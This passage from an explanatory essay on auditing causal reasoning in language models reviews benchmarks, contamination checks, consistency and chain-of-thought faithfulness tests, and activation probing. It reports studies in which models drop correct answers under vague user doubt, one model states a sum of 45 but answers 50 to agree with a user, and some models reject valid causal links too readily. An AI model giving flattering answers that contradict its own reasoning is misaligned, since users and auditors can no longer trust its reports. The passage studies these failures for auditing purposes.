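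The records suggest that it does. Most of the oiled machines are old, so 50% of them break down, compared with 32% of the others. To find the effect of an intervention, we have to give both groups the same mix of ages:

P(breaks | do(oil)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35  
P(breaks | do(no oil)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

Oil makes a breakdown less likely, so the answer is no.

Corr2Cause works in the opposite direction, from correlations to graphs. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, listed every distinct graph with two to six variables, worked out which variables would correlate in each, and grouped the graphs that imply the same pattern. The model reads the pattern, with letters standing for the variables, and judges a causal claim, which counts as valid only if it is true of every graph in the group.

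Suppose there are three variables, A, B and C, and no hidden ones. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. If C caused either of them, A and B would correlate too, so both must cause C. This gives the graph A → C ← B, the same as in the factory example, and the claim that A directly causes C is valid. Now suppose instead that A and B do correlate, but are independent given C, meaning that the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of C. Three graphs fit this pattern: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. A causes C only in the first, so the same claim is now invalid.

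About 19% of the claims in Corr2Cause are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" would be right more than 80% of the time. Researchers therefore report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of claims the model labels valid that are valid) with recall (the share of valid claims that the model labels valid). A model that always answers "invalid" has an F1 of 0.

### Later scores and where they came from

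None of the 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested in 2023 did well on Corr2Cause. GPT-4's F1 score was 29%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Further training on the benchmark raised one model's score to 95%, but the score fell to 55% when the researchers reworded the questions. Another model's score fell from 86% to 47% when they renamed the variables.

By July 2025, models that reason at length before answering were doing much better. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports an F1 of 66% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 65% for DeepSeek-R1. Splitting the task into four prompts raised these scores to 84% and 80%. The prompts had the model find which variables are directly linked, find where two arrows must meet, work out the direction of other arrows, and check the claim. These are the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard statistical method for inferring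 causal graphs. The single prompt also spelled out the steps, so the gain over GPT-4 comes partly from better instructions. The experiment shows that the models could follow a causal method fairly well when given one.

Scores on CLadder have come close to the maximum. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the benchmark's own program and published these results in October 2026:

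| System | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 71.0% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version) | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | |

The last row is awkward because the random forest, a simple statistical classifier, used only surface features of each question, such as its length, whether it contained certain words, and which of the first two probabilities was larger. In the question about oil, comparing the first two figures in the table (80% and 60%) gives the right answer without adjusting for age.

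Clarke and colleagues think that the leading models have probably learned such patterns from the many copies of CLadder data online. Four open models that had scored between 52% and 64% all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples. When they deleted the background and the description of the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities, so that nobody could calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

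Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The graph can be partly redundant. In the oil example, the figures for old and new machines already suggest that age matters, so a good reasoner might not need the graph. Models that had learned only the benchmark's shortcuts should also have found the easiest one. In one type of question, the answer to whether X affects Y is always no, and the answer to whether X does *not* affect Y is always yes. The random forest got all of these right, while GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 70%. Extended reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's overall score by 15 points, which would be odd if the models only had to recognise a pattern. The models probably do work out many of the answers, but we can't tell how many from a CLadder score.

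Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The random forest they had trained on CLadder scored 79%. CounterBench must therefore have surface patterns of its own, which makes it a poor test of causal reasoning too.

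### What a sound test needs

A test of whether models can predict the effects of interventions needs questions like the one about oil, where the effect of the intervention and the correlation point in opposite directions. Otherwise a model that confuses the two will pass.

An audit also has to control for names that suggest an answer. Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink and its effects on health, calling the drink "HealthPlus" in some prompts and "UltraSugar" in others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash always concluded that HealthPlus was beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, regardless of the name or the data. Each model was right in two of the four combinations, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between them. These models are old, but the design is still good because changing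 the name and the data separately shows which one affects the answer.

Replacing every variable name with a letter prevents a language model from reciting a published causal graph, but it also prevents the model from using the background knowledge that makes it useful. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a compromise that joins many small, known causal relations into new random graphs. The names keep their meaning and the model has no published graph to recite, although its training data may still include the individual relations.

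When a causal graph has been published, there is a real danger that a language model will recite it from memory. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a test from January 2026 in which researchers asked GPT-5-nano to list the arrows in several well-known and lesser-known networks. The model recited Asia, a small textbook network about lung disease, almost perfectly. For another network, it listed 15 arrows, two of which were right.

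Other checks are less direct. *DMCD* (2026) asked its model to complete sentences from the papers that introduced its datasets, and to identify those papers from descriptions of the variables. It then renamed the variables and reworded the descriptions. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (November 2026) reports how many of a dataset's variable names a model can recall. It concedes that a model could fail to recall the names and still have seen the causal relations elsewhere.

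In August 2026, Kitson and Constantinou published a larger check for leaked information in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*. They combined language models' suggestions with statistical algorithms to reconstruct 26 published networks, and disguised the variable names to prevent recall. In the Asia network, for example, "asia" became "endemic_travel". Afterwards, they had Claude Opus 4.5 rate from 0 to 10 how easily someone could identify each network from the disguised prompt.

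The disguises often failed. Alarm, a patient-monitoring network, was rated 9 from its variable names alone, because it had 37 variables and some described ventilation or heart rate. The rating for Mildew fell from 7 to 2, but Barley's rose from 4 to 8. Some names also revealed an arrow, such as one that described a clotting disorder as "vaccine-induced". Another Claude model had written the disguised names and descriptions after being shown the true network.

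Kitson and Constantinou found no significant relation between these ratings and how much the combination improved on the better of its two parts. This is weak evidence against recall, because if a language model had reproduced a whole network from memory, the statistical algorithms could not have improved on it. Their results for each network allow a better comparison. The language models alone had an average F1 of 0.56 on the 13 networks that were easiest to identify and 0.58 on the other 13. Recognising a network doesn't seem to have helped much, though the networks also differ in size and difficulty, and the ratings are one model's opinion.

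### Does it help to intervene?

Correlations often leave several graphs possible, and experiments can choose between them. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argued in May 2026 that language models need this help because the usual training methods can't teach them to tell similar graphs apart. They treat a language model as a kernel predictor, which scores an answer by its similarity to what the model has learned. If a right answer and a wrong one have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, their scores can differ by at most

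Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits the size of the predictor's weights and κ the size of its internal representations. Descriptions of large graphs can be almost identical, which makes δ very small. When δ shrinks by a factor of 100, the largest possible difference in score shrinks by a factor of 10.

The theorem only covers training that barely changes a model's internal representations. It is uncertain whether this holds for ordinary language models, especially when they reason in many steps. Roy and Parbhoo's main example doesn't support their case either. They compare a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, with a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, and say that the two require opposite answers. But both graphs imply the same correlations, so Corr2Cause groups them together with one correct answer, that the correlations don't show whether V₁ causes V₂.

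Intervening on V₁ would distinguish the chain from the fork, because it would affect V₃ only in the chain. In Roy and Parbhoo's method, A-CBO, a language model proposes candidate graphs and then answers yes-or-no questions about such interventions. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each graph. Roy and Parbhoo report that A-CBO matched specially trained models on Corr2Cause and beat them by an average of 24% on an extended version with up to 24 variables. However, every claim in the extended version is invalid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would get a perfect score.

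Nobody carries out the interventions, either. The model has to imagine the results from the same list of correlations, and for the chain and the fork it can only guess. (The paper's guarantee of fast convergence also can't be right in general. With 100 candidate graphs and answers that are correct 80% of the time, it gives at least an 84% chance of finding the true graph within four questions. But four yes-or-no answers can tell apart at most 16 graphs.)

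*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) lets models run experiments in simulated worlds. Each world has four to seven unnamed variables linked by linear equations with random noise. An agent sees 15 to 50 rows of data, may set a limited number of variables to values of its choice, and then submits a causal graph. The worlds are random, so a model cannot answer by remembering a graph. The table gives the September 2026 results as directed F1, which counts an arrow as correct only if it points the right way.

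| Method | Without interventions | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graph | 23.6% | |

The PC algorithm improved greatly with interventions because it had left many links undirected without them. A simple rule picked the variable with the most undirected links, raised its value, and checked which of its neighbours changed. Sonnet scored lower with interventions, which could be due to chance since there were only 48 worlds, but neither language model came close to the algorithm's improvement.

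They also made a different kind of mistake. With interventions, 67% of the algorithm's arrows were correct, compared with 35% for both Sonnet and random graphs. Sonnet did better than random overall only because it found somewhat more of the true arrows. Random graphs did well because the true graphs were dense. In a typical world with five variables, six of the ten pairs had an arrow. In a trial with sparser graphs, the random score fell to 16.9%.

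The test was hard for language models partly because they had to read raw columns of numbers and couldn't write code. Tools for calculating correlations didn't help, because the models then spent more effort on testing and intervened less. A model that could write programs might run the PC algorithm. Du and colleagues found in 2025 that letting models write code improved their results on every type of causal problem tested. In an audit, though, success with code would show that the model can choose a good method, but not that its other judgments rest on a causal model.

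### Policies in the real world

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, March 2026) tests models on real policies, which seldom come with a causal graph. Each task, drawn from one of 744 social-science studies, describes a policy, its setting and the aim of the research, and the model has to design a study of the policy's effects. For a regional tax cut, it might propose comparing growth before and after the cut in regions that had it and regions that did not. The answer should also include the assumption that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the cut, and a way to check it. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and chose the right statistical model in 49.3% of cases. A system in which several agents proposed and criticised designs improved scores by up to 25.1%. The answer key is the design that the original researchers used, so some answers marked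 wrong may be reasonable alternatives.

Another approach is to ask models which way an effect went. In spring 2026, *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policy questions that published research had already answered. Some of the findings are what most people would expect, such as that people use more healthcare when public insurance expands. Others are counter-intuitive. For example, when daycare centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. Each model answered every question ten times with each of five types of prompt, for 8,000 answers in total.

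In 14 cases the model only had to say yes or no, and accuracy was 98.7%. This means little, because the right answer was "no" in at least 13 of them. In the other 26, the model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. Average accuracy was about the same when the result was obvious (68.2%) as when it was counter-intuitive (69.0%).

Whether a case was counter-intuitive did affect how much the models gained from reasoning. When He asked a plain question, accuracy was 70% on the counter-intuitive three-way cases and about 73% on the rest. An instruction to think step by step raised these figures to 84% and about 97%. He suggests that a model's first intuition influences the reasoning that follows. If so, the problem doesn't affect all language models. GPT-5.2 was right on 94.5% of the counter-intuitive three-way cases, compared with 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and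 43.2% for GPT-4.1. The prompt could matter even more than the choice of model. When it included a fictitious consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy on all the three-way cases fell from 72% to 34%, about the level of guessing.

He also found that models did no better on studies with more citations, and takes this as evidence against the parrot theory. But he had chosen prominent studies, so the models' training data probably covered all of them. The models were right about the daycare fines only 39% of the time, although the experiment is famous. A model can evidently give the wrong answer even when the correct one appeared many times in its training data. The other very difficult case, on laws about carrying concealed handguns, is less informative because researchers still dispute the result.

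### What a high score can establish

The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger models were available by the end of 2026. They may well score higher, but readers would still need to ask what a high score means.

It may mean that a model has learned causal facts, such as that oil prevents breakdowns. The models in Kitson and Constantinou's study had learned many such facts. When they found a true link between two variables, they got its direction right 96% of the time. They were worse at identifying which links were direct. Of the arrows they wrongly added, 31% joined variables with only an indirect effect on each other, and 30% joined variables with a common cause. Causal facts could help a model guess that Kate's oil would have saved the machine, but those facts alone would lead to the same guess for a machine that needs oil from both women.

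Applying a given causal model is a separate ability. If the prompt explains that the machine has two oil points and that each woman can fill only one, the system should work out that Kate's oil alone would have had no effect. CLadder tests this kind of calculation, but a convincing result would require new problems that can't be solved with the benchmark's shortcuts.

Showing that a system uses a causal model without being prompted is harder. All these tests present the question as causal, and many also supply the graph or the method. Someone who asks an AI system to write up the factory accident will probably do neither. To test for unprompted use, an auditor could leave the detail about the two oil points in the machine's manual, file the manual with the other accident papers, and ask only for an ordinary incident report. The auditor could then check whether the detail changes what the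 system writes about Kate.

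## Do a model's stated causal reasons fit together, and do they produce its answers?

The simplest way to find out what an AI system assumes about the factory is to ask why it blames Kate. If it replies that either woman's oil would have kept the machine running, it has stated version (a), and the auditor has learned this without varying the story or looking inside the network. But the auditor still has to check whether the system's other answers contradict this reason, and whether the system reached its verdict in some other way and wrote the reason afterwards.

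### Turning an answer into a graph

It is hard to compare a page of prose with a causal model, so researchers first convert the prose into a graph. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, do this for WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions adapted from websites such as Quora. One asks what would have followed if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. Such questions have no single right answer, so the benchmark scores how well an answer supports its own conclusions:

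1. A language model, GPT-5.4, splits the answer into short claims, which become the nodes of a graph.
2. It labels the relations between the claims. "The bearing ran dry, so it overheated" gives a causal arrow, while "the machine was an old one" is only background.
3. For each causal arrow, GPT-5.4 judges whether the answer explicitly supports that link in that direction. The share of supported arrows is the process score.
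4. It also marks the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer keeps to the premise and explains the mechanisms. These marks give the rubric score.

The final score is the average of the two. The table shows the two best of the six models tested and the errors in their answers that had a final score under 60. One answer can have several errors.

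| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Process score | 65.94% | 63.39% |
| Rubric score | 63.31% | 54.82% |
| Final score | 64.62% | 59.11% |
| Weak answers with an unsupported link or missing step | 49.3% | 60.6% |
| Weak answers with a broken chain of consequences | 42.0% | 41.3% |
| Weak answers with too little about mechanisms | 18.8% | 34.9% |
| Weak answers that drift from the premise | 14.5% | 30.3% |
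| Weak answers that miss the question's own criteria | 15.9% | 27.5% |

Unsupported links and missing steps were the most common error for all six models. The models' ranking doesn't seem to depend on using an OpenAI model as the judge, since Claude Sonnet 5 ranked them in the same order.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the process score measures whether the text supports a link, not whether the link is true. An answer in which the phase of the moon causes the breakdown can get full marks for process if it states the link plainly. The rubric does penalise factual errors, but it also requires things that a causal model doesn't need. One answer about the pilots got 3 out of 10 on a criterion because it didn't explain how the country might have come to accept women in combat. An intervention overrides a variable's usual causes, so the reasoning about its consequences can be correct without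 that history.

An auditor also can't yet run the graph as a causal model, because its nodes are whole claims, such as "Kate left the machine dry", rather than variables that can take different values. To calculate what would have happened with K = 1, the auditor has to merge claims about the same variable and find an equation for B, which the arrows alone don't supply.

### Links that the text leaves out

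Human checkers accepted between 88.7% and 92.3% of the arrows extracted for WhatIfBench, yet the models' process scores ranged from only 54% to 66%. The automatic judge's strictness probably explains much of this gap, since it is instructed to reject any link the answer leaves implicit, even a plausible one. The score therefore depends partly on how explicitly a model writes, and a good explanation can lose marks for omitting an obvious step.

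Implicit links also make it harder to extract causal graphs from a model's reasoning. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, checked the graphs extracted from 50 pieces of written reasoning about causal problems. Extraction was clean in 28 cases. In 14, the reasoning relied on a causal link without naming it, and in six, the graph contained an invented link. The other problems were metaphors and nested conditions. Overall, the extraction found 82% of the links, and 91% of the links it produced were correct.

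At these rates, extraction is more likely to miss part of a long explanation than a short one. If each link has an 82% chance of being found, independently of the others, the chance of finding all four links in a chain is 0.82⁴, or about 45%. An auditor could easily mistake a link that the extraction missed for a step that the system skipped.

It can also be unclear what counts as an extraction error. In Chang and Geng's example of an invented link, GPT-5.2 had written that regression to the mean was "evidence of a natural ceiling effect", and the extracted graph had an arrow from the ceiling effect to regression to the mean. The idea came from GPT-5.2, so the extraction was arguably faithful to bad reasoning. In another example, the model wrote that nobody could isolate the effect of monetary policy on Germany's hyperinflation without considering selection effects. The extraction turned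 this into an arrow from selection bias to the validity of the conclusion. That arrow describes the strength of an argument rather than anything that happened in the German economy.

Missing arrows are harder still to interpret. One problem concerned the US government's Prohibition-era policy of having poison added to industrial alcohol. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the policy caused deaths by putting methanol into alcohol that people drank. It didn't mention that stricter enforcement might have led to both more poisoning and more desperate drinking. The extracted graph correctly has no arrow for enforcement, but we can't tell from it whether the model assumed that enforcement had no effect or never considered it. An auditor who cares about a missing arrow has to ask the model about it directly.

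### Checking answers against one another

Follow-up questions can also show whether the reasons are consistent. Suppose a system gives these three answers about the factory:

1. If Kate had oiled the machine, the bearing would not have overheated.
2. The machine breaks if the bearing overheats, and not otherwise.
3. If Kate had oiled the machine, it would still have broken down.

Let H be 1 if the bearing overheats. In the first answer, do(K = 1) gives H = 0, and in the second, B = H. Together these imply that the machine would have run, which contradicts the third answer, that it would have broken. Any two of the answers are compatible, so an auditor who compared them only in pairs would miss the contradiction.

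The contradiction doesn't show which answer is false. If the first is false, Kate's oil was not enough to cool the bearing, as in version (b). If the second is false, the machine can break in some other way. If the third is false, Kate could have prevented the breakdown. Asking whether oil from both women would have kept the bearing cool could help distinguish these possibilities.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more automatic test called double counterfactual consistency. A model answers a question, changes one of the question's premises, answers the new question, then reverses the change and answers again. It passes if its first and third answers match. For example, a model could say whether Kate's oil would have saved a machine that needs oil from only one person, answer again after changing the machine so that it needs oil from both women, and answer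 a third time after changing it back.

The test needs no answer key, so it is easy to run, but a model can pass while being wrong every time. A system that answers "yes, Kate could have saved it" at all three stages passes even though it ignored the change. The test would also miss the three contradictory answers above, because it compares two answers to the same question. In a vignette, an auditor can catch the first kind of failure by also checking the middle answer, since the story specifies how the changed machine works.

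A failure can also be misleading. Lin and colleagues tried the test on six small open models, using maths problems and short computer programs. The models had to write the changes themselves. In one failure they examined, Phi-4 had reversed its own change incorrectly, so it ended up answering a different question from the original, and its different answer did not contradict the first. The scoring program could also count two equal numbers as different if the model formatted them differently.

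Another weakness is that the model normally writes all three answers in one continuous response, so it can see its first answer when it gives the third. Lin and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass may simply learn to make the two match, and they had to stop training early to prevent this. They suggest running the three stages separately when this is a concern, and it usually is in an audit.

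### Pressure from the user

Consistency tests are harder when the user objects. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), Chang asked models whether causal claims in short stories were sound, then told the models they were probably wrong and should think again. Chang did this whether or not the first answer was correct, and added no facts about the case.

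| | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Correct after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

A fixed causal model implies the same answer however doubtful the user sounds. A system might reasonably treat the user's doubt as a reason to check its work, but then it should mostly change wrong answers. GPT-5.2 did so, correcting 64.9% of its errors while abandoning few correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected all its errors but also reversed three quarters of its correct answers, so it was apparently responding to the challenge more than to the case. Vague doubt did more damage than open argument for the flawed claim, which Chang found had almost no effect on most of the models.

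These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may be steadier. The test is still useful because an auditor's follow-up questions can sound like doubt. An auditor who asks "are you sure that Kate could have prevented it?" may change the answer and then record an inconsistency that the question created. It is safer to word the follow-up neutrally and put it to a fresh copy of the system.

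Models can also reject causal claims too readily. In another part of the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid causal links and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 40%, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted every one. All the models rejected at least 96% of the invalid links. If a system that behaves like Haiku denies that Kate's omission caused the breakdown, its answer may reflect general caution rather than version (b) of the factory. An auditor can test for this by adding a few cases in which the causal link is beyond dispute.

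Under pressure, a model sometimes gives an answer that contradicts its own reasoning. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes an arithmetic problem for which the user had suggested the answer 50. Llama 3.3 worked out that 20 + 25 = 45, then answered 50 to agree with the user. An auditing program could detect this without knowing the right answer, because it checked only whether the steps supported the conclusion. When the program pointed out the contradiction, the model changed its answer to 45. Chang's study reports the same kind of mismatch in causal problems, where a model explains that a hidden factor undermines a claim and then labels the claim valid.

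In the *RAudit* experiments, models abandoned correct answers in 30.1% of causal cases but only 2.1% of maths cases. Part of this difference may come from the test, since the maths problems included a wrong hint, while on the causal problems the models were pressured after giving a first answer. The results also depended on which model judged the responses. When Chang and Geng replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 as the judge of the same responses, the measured rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned correct answers rose from 17.1% to 33.3%.

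In 51 causal cases, no version of the audit could correct the error. The reasoning was well organised and supported the conclusion, but both were wrong.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Llama's sum of 45 did not determine its answer of 50. Most cases are less obvious because the reasoning and the answer agree. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the model takes it as input when generating the rest. An explanation written after the verdict can't have produced it, but may still accurately describe what did.

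Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measure how much a chain of thought influences a model's answer by intervening on the model's activations. They run the model on a question once with written reasoning and once without. They then repeat the first run, but at one layer they replace the activations at the positions of the reasoning text with activations from the second run. If the answer depends on the original activations at those positions, the probability of a chosen reference answer should fall. As a control, they replace activations at the same number of randomly chosen positions elsewhere in the text.

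Let D be the fall in the log-probability of the answer when they replace the reasoning activations, and C the fall in the control. Falls below zero count as zero. The chain-of-thought mediation index for that layer is

max(0, D − C) / (D + C)

with a further rule that sets it to zero if both falls are tiny. For example, if D is 0.9 and C is 0.3, the index is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues applied this to eleven fairly small open models on general-knowledge questions. Averaged over layers, the index ranged from 0 to 0.123. It was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which was specially trained for reasoning, and 0.0065 for phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but had no such training. On questions about common misconceptions, the index was nearly always close to zero. On maths problems, it tended to be higher when the solution took several steps, which makes sense if the model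 needs the text to keep track of intermediate results.

The low scores may suggest that these models mostly ignored their own reasoning, but there are other explanations:

- An average over layers hides a strong effect in one place. A model with an index of 0.8 at one of its forty layers and 0 at the rest would average 0.02.
- The network may copy information from the reasoning to other positions in its early layers. Replacing the reasoning activations at a later layer then has little effect, even though the text mattered. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point this out themselves.
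- The index is also zero when D and C are equal, however large they are. If the answer depends heavily on both the question and the reasoning, the control can cancel the effect of the reasoning.
- Reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely counts as having no effect. If that answer is the correct one, the index will miss bad reasoning that led the model astray.

Some of the numbers may also be unreliable, because two quite different models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical results in every column. A high index shows that the answer depended on the activations at the reasoning positions, but a low one doesn't settle whether it did.

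### Editing the reasons

Researchers can also edit the reasoning text, which doesn't require access to activations. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata interrupted nine open models at five points in their reasoning, made one of seven kinds of edit, and let each model continue. Some edits added a wrong step or a false fact, others added random characters or an unrelated Wikipedia passage, and one paraphrased all the reasoning so far. The problems covered maths, science and logic, including some causal judgment questions.

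In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts, even after an edit introduced a wrong step or a false fact. They often flagged the edit, writing "Wait" and explaining what was wrong, which shows that they had processed the text and rejected part of it. So an unchanged answer after an edit is weak evidence that a model doesn't use its stated reasons. The study also used only problems that every model had already solved, which makes recovery more likely.

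Paraphrasing did the most harm, although it was meant to preserve the content. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in ordinary reasoning, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. For three of the models, the reasoning also became about 60% shorter. The written reasoning evidently influenced the answer, but partly through its tone, which a causal graph extracted from the text would omit.

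In another experiment, von Recum and colleagues had one model continue another's reasoning from an edit 30% of the way through. A small model succeeded on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own reasoning and on 67.1% when it continued that of a much stronger model. The stronger model succeeded on 99.3% when it continued its own reasoning and on 97.1% when it continued the small model's. Switching the model that wrote the opening changed the success rate by about two percentage points, compared with more than 30 for switching the model that finished. The opening reasons did little to determine the answer, though the text each model wrote afterwards may have done more.

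Criticizing a model's reasons can also change its answer. In the *Epistemic Regret Minimization* study, GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% of its causal errors after feedback on the answer alone, and 77.6% after criticism of its causal reasoning. However, the criticism drew on the benchmark's notes about each problem, so it gave the model new information. The result shows that GPT-5.2 could use a causal argument, but not that its original reasons had produced its mistakes.

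One way to avoid the problem is to calculate the answer from the stated reasons. In *Causal-Audit* (2026), Lan, Yin and colleagues have a language model propose causal links from an action to an outcome, each marked as an increase or a decrease. A program then multiplies the signs along each path. If oil reduces friction and friction increases breakdowns, the result is (−1)(+1) = −1, so oil makes breakdowns less likely. The program weighs the paths against one another to get the answer, but a language model can give the answer instead when the evidence is weak or conflicting. When the answer comes from the program, an auditor can see which reasons produced it. The links can still be false, since a language model proposes and checks them. Signed paths also can't express that a machine needs oil from two people, so this system could not distinguish version (a) from version (b).

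### What an explanation is worth to an auditor

Even if a written explanation didn't produce the verdict, an auditor can use it to choose which change to the story to try first. If a system's stated reason for blaming Kate is that her oil alone would have saved the machine, its blame should usually fall when the story is changed so that the machine needs oil from both women. If the blame stays the same, the system may have another reason for blaming Kate, such as that she noticed the problem and told nobody, and the auditor can vary that next.

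The explanation also matters when people will act on it. A manager who reads in an incident report that Kate could have saved the machine may discipline her, so the auditor should check that claim against the machine's manual even if the system's verdict never depended on it.

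## Can probing show which causal factors a model uses?

A system's written reasons can leave out a fact that shaped its verdict, or include one that didn't. Researchers can also look for such facts inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's activations. To test whether a language model represents the fact that Kate oiled the machine, we would collect many stories in which she does or doesn't oil it, record the activations at one layer for each story, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart.

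The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations, W is a table of learned weights with a row for each possible answer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With only two answers, the probe reduces to a single direction w in the space of activations. The probability that Kate oiled the machine is 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), so a score w·x of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%.

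If the probe is accurate on new stories, the activations contain information about K, but the later layers may not use it. A probe can often recover facts that have no effect on the answer, such as whether Kate's name came before Janet's.

### Is it the network or the probe?

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels, for instance by giving every occurrence of a word the same arbitrary label. If the probe predicts the random labels about as well as the real ones, its accuracy is little evidence about the network. Jin and Rinard (2024) note in *Latent Causal Probing* that this has happened on some tasks.

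Another control is to probe a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, but it turns the prompt into a long list of numbers from which a probe can still recover a good deal. Researchers can also train a classifier on the text alone. If it does as well as the probe, they can learn more by probing for facts that a story implies but doesn't state, such as whether the machine has oil in it.

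Unlike these controls, the one Jin and Rinard propose comes with a formal guarantee. They studied a language model trained on short programs for steering a robot around a grid. Each training text gave the starting grid, the final grid and the program, but never the grids in between. Jin and Rinard describe this data with a structural causal model, in which the current grid and each action determine the next grid. They ask whether a probe can read the intermediate grids from the language model's activations.

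To separate the language model's contribution from the probe's, researchers train a second probe on labels calculated under different rules. For instance, the new rules might swap the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right." Suppose the first probe is right 90% of the time and the second 70%. The difference must come from what the language model learned, provided that the new rules are no harder to probe for than the real ones. This has to hold both when the network was trained under the same rules as the labels and when it wasn't. Swapping left and right meets that condition by symmetry.

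Jin and Rinard found evidence that their model represented the hidden grids, and that this representation extended to new sequences of actions. Their method would be hard to use on a story about a factory, because someone would have to work out what the training text would have been like if oil worked differently. The method also can't show that the network uses a representation, only that the representation came from training.

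### Editing what the probe finds

Causal probing tests for use. Suppose the story stops before the breakdown and asks whether the machine will keep running. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a probe for K at one layer.
2. Run the network on the original story, in which neither woman oils the machine, as far as that layer.
3. Edit the activations along the probe's direction until the probe reads K = 1.
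4. Run the remaining layers on the edited activations.
5. Compare the new answer with the one that the supposed causal model predicts.

If the network assumes version (a), in which one person's oil is enough, its answer should change to "yes". If it assumes version (b), in which the machine needs oil from both women, its answer should stay "no". An auditor could get the same two predictions by rewriting the sentence about Kate, but that would change everything the network does with the sentence, whereas the edit tests one representation.

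Researchers can either erase a property or switch its value. For a probe direction w of length 1, the simplest versions are

erase: x′ = x − (w·x)w  
switch: x′ = x − 2(w·x)w

If the score w·x is −3, erasing makes it 0 and switching makes it +3. Erasing can show that an answer depends on K, while switching can show whether it depends on K in the predicted way. Erasing also leaves K with no value, which is odd because in any real story Kate either oils the machine or doesn't, and neither version of the factory implies what should happen in that case.

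Both of these edits are linear. If the network encodes the property in a more complicated way, researchers can train a small neural network as the probe and change the activations by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's error relative to the desired reading and α is the size of the step. This is more flexible but also riskier. The same technique produces images that fool classifiers, so it may change the probe's reading without changing whatever the network uses.

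Edits need their own controls. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares its edits with random ones of the same length, which had much less effect. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) also pushes the activations towards the wrong group of diagnoses, to check whether any push towards medical content would help. In that study, probes could separate the concepts almost equally well at every layer, but the effect of an edit depended on where the researchers made it, so a layer where a concept is easy to read may be a poor place to change it.

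### A board game learned from lists of moves

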